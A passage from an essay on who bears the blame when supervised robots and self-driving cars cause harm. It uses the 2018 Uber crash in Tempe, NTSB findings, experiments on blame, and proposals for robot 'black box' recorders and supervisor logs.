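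- At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.
- At 0.02 seconds, Vasquez turned the steering wheel.

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. When the alert sounded, it was less than 4 metres away from her.

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it never identified her as walking across the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

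Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The car gave no warning when the pause began. If it still could not avoid a collision after the pause by braking within its limit of 7 metres per second squared, it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour and was some 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. Braking at the limit from that moment would have cut the speed at impact to about 18 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

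The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, used a real car and a moving dummy, and found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

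Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second employee and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

A camera in each car filmed the driver, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anybody had checked Vasquez's recordings. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

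### A duty she could have met

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She did so 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it.

She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed that she hadn't touched it. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show while looking at work messages. The camera could not see the bottom of the console, so the car's many recordings still left some room for dispute.

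An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, according to the NTSB. That is little time, since Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over. But Uber told its drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and it had trained Vasquez to expect people crossing the road. If she had been watching, she would probably have slowed the car, and she might have stopped it.

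The crash is therefore a poor example of somebody who had no power to prevent the harm. Vasquez knew the rule about phones and could have followed it without unusual concentration. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of watching a machine that nearly always works, but that is a better excuse for a driver whose mind wanders after half an hour than for Vasquez, who began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road.

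Uber had much more power than Vasquez did, though. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car, fitted a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, dropped the one-second pause and tested at no more than 25 miles per hour. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Vasquez couldn't have made any of these changes, or even insisted on having a colleague in the car.

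The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers, its failure to guard against their inattention, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency's task is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

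Police and prosecutors focused mainly on the driver, Vasquez. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family that month. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

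It was fair to hold Vasquez responsible for looking away, but unfair that only she ended up with a criminal record, since Uber had removed the emergency braking, the second employee and any real check on whether she was watching. Elish's argument does not excuse Vasquez, but it holds for how the law divided the blame in this case.

### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that the public would have divided the blame in a similar way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers feared that juries would react too weakly to faulty software,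 and they preferred national safety rules to standards that emerge from court cases.

How a company describes its robot may also affect whom people blame. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) review earlier experiments on robots that make mistakes. In one by Furlough and colleagues, people who read that a robot was not autonomous blamed it about as much as they blamed the surroundings. When they read that it was autonomous, they blamed it almost as much as the human working with it. In another experiment, however, people held a partner more responsible if it seemed less capable of acting for itself. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it would be rash to predict how a jury would respond to the word "autonomous" in an advertisement.

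People also prefer a robot that blames itself for a mistake to one that blames its user or the team. That could be convenient for a company, since an apology like the one in Urumqi may satisfy the public even if no human is held accountable.

Hindsight also counts against the operator. Stedtler and Leventi note that people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was. American television repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez glancing down beside footage of the road ahead. Viewers knew, as Vasquez had not, that a woman was about to appear. A court that judges a robot's supervisor from a video will also know the outcome in advance.

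### Duties that a person can carry out

The obvious remedy is to give the supervisor only duties she has the authority, time and equipment to perform. A company can test this before anybody is hurt. Suppose supervisors must stop a robot within 30 seconds of an alert that it is pushing against someone. The company could send 20 unannounced test alerts during ordinary shifts. If staff respond in time to 19 of them, a supervisor who misses a real alert has probably been careless, or at least has something to explain. If they respond in time to only 12, the company has set a duty that staff can't reliably meet, and it should answer for the result.

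Authority is harder to test. Vasquez could brake, but she had no say in how many people sat in the car. A supervisor with the right to refuse more robots may never use it if she needs her job, so she would be safer if someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an insurer, had to approve its staffing.

Another remedy is to make the company liable alongside the individual, as Perez's lawyers are trying to do with Starship, but a company's payment does not necessarily protect the individual from prosecution. Uber reached a settlement, and its driver still faced a criminal case. Prosecutors also find one person's carelessness easier to prove than a series of decisions by engineers and managers, each of which may look reasonable by itself. Britain's offence for managers who hide safety information helps with this, but it would not cover a decision like Uber's staffing change, which was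 no secret.

The law could also protect a person whom the machine failed to warn. British law generally protects the person in the driving seat until the car has signalled her to take over and the time allowed has run out. German law gives nearly the same protection to remote supervisors, because the duties it lists for them begin when the vehicle sends a signal.

A rule that nobody is to blame without an alert shouldn't cover every job. It would have excused Vasquez completely, because she got no useful warning, yet Uber had hired her to watch the road because its system was unfinished and would miss things. The rule suits a supervisor who answers calls from robots, but not one whose job is to notice what the robots miss. The employment contract and training should make clear which job a supervisor has, and the company shouldn't be able to decide this after an accident.

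A company could also abuse the rule by sending an alert for every shadow on the pavement. If a supervisor gets 200 false alarms a shift and ignores the one real alert, the company can truthfully say it warned her. Her protection should therefore depend on whether a reasonable person could have picked out the real alert.

### A flight recorder for robots

All these remedies need evidence of what happened. Stedtler and Leventi describe an experiment by Monroe and Malle in which people revised their judgements of blame when given new evidence, so a good record might help people correct a hasty first impression.

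Alan Winfield, a roboticist who helped draft the British principles of robotics, has proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), the box would record what the robot's sensors detected, the commands to its motors, its software's decisions, its position, its battery level and its network connection, all with the date and time. When full, the box would overwrite its oldest data. A flight recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds.

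Investigators would then ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repetition. Winfield and colleagues want them to use why-because analysis, in which investigators list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but didn't. They draw a diagram that links causes to the accident and test each link by asking whether the effect would still have occurred without the supposed cause.

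An invented case illustrates the method. Rose, an elderly woman, climbs on a chair, falls and is too weak to call out. Her care robot fails to raise the alarm. She had forgotten to put on her fall bracelet that day, and a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which damaged its sensors. Without a recorder, people might well blame Rose or the cleaner.

The black box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in Rose's home. The bracelet sent its signal through the same hub, so it would not have worked even if she had worn it. The robot had detected the fault and asked aloud for help, but Rose apparently didn't understand the problem and could not have repaired it. The cleaner was following the housing complex's rule on infection control. The investigators recommend adding a second means of communication and having the robot report such faults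 to an engineer.

The same test would identify several causes of the Tempe crash. Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road, or if Volvo's emergency braking had been on. The test shows that both mattered, but it can't determine how to divide the blame, which a court still has to decide.

Winfield and colleagues propose a team of five: an independent lead investigator, an independent expert on robots, another on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the accident site, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer know the most about the site and the robot, but they also work for the organisations with the most to lose. Nobody on the team represents the operator, although a trade union representative, or at least another experienced operator, could explain what the job is like on a busy evening.

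The researchers planned to test the process on three staged accidents, involving a care robot, an educational toy robot and an autonomous vehicle. Volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators. A useful trial would give the recorder's data to only half the investigators and compare the two groups' conclusions, because the invented case assumes that the data lead to the right answer.

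Aviation safety investigators keep their work separate from efforts to punish people, so that staff will talk openly about mistakes. This separation conflicts with using the records to clear a supervisor in court. A sensible compromise would be to let courts see the recorded data but keep what the supervisor tells safety investigators confidential.

### What the log must contain

An ethical black box records the robot's side of events. A supervisor needs a record of her own side as well. Suppose the pavement robot that knocked a man over detects at 14:02:10 that it is pushing against him, and somebody stops it at 14:03:41. The robot's data would be identical in these three cases:

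| | Distracted supervisor | Overloaded supervisor | Supervisor alerted late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot detects contact | 14:02:10 | 14:02:10 | 14:02:10 |
| Alert appears on her screen | 14:02:11 | 14:02:11 | 14:03:36 |
| Other urgent alerts waiting | None | Two | None |
| She presses stop | 14:03:41 | 14:03:41 | 14:03:41 |

The supervisor whose alert came late responded to it in five seconds. The company's network, or perhaps its software, caused the delay. To someone with only the robot's data, all three supervisors would seem to have ignored the man for a minute and a half.

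To tell these cases apart, the log should contain:

- who was logged in, when her shift began and when she last had a break
- how many robots she was covering, and which other alerts were open
- when each alert left the robot, when it appeared on her screen and when she opened it
- the video and other information that her screen actually displayed
- which orders she could give, which she gave and how the robot responded
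- the software version, and any safety function that somebody had switched off
- how many false alarms she had received that day

The clocks in the robot and the control room must agree. If they differ by ten seconds, the log could make a supervisor who responded quickly look slow.

The log should keep the video as the remote supervisor received it, because the robot's own copy may be sharper or less delayed. In Tempe, Herzberg became visible in the forward-facing camera's video only about 2 seconds before the impact, which seemed to help the driver. But the recording was darker than the real scene. When police returned to the road at night, an officer driving slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (about 194 metres) away. A remote supervisor usually sees the scene only on a screen, so an exact copy of the video she received would show nearly everything she could have seen.

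Even a complete log can't prove that the named person was paying attention. An unread alert looks the same in the log whether she was watching football or had fainted. A camera pointed at her face would help, but it would mean filming an employee all day, and Uber's cameras did little good while nobody watched the recordings. Random test alerts would measure attention less precisely but be less intrusive.

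The deployer usually holds the log, but it may also have the most to hide. The mother of the girl injured in Xiangyang could not get the log. Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data, but the NTSB is a federal agency with the authority to investigate. An injured pedestrian has no such authority, and a newly dismissed supervisor may have lost access to the records that would clear her.

Storing the full logs with a government body would create privacy problems, since the recordings include strangers in the street and people in their own homes. The deployer could instead keep the log and send a digital fingerprint of it every hour to an independent body, such as an insurers' association. If anybody later altered the data, it would no longer match the fingerprint, which works like the checksum of a robot's safety settings. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents. After an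 injury, the deployer should have to preserve the log and give the relevant parts to the injured person, the supervisor and any investigator.

A robot's recorder should also keep data for much longer than a flight recorder does. Someone with a broken hip may not speak to a lawyer for weeks, and a recorder that holds 25 hours would overwrite the data from the accident before then.
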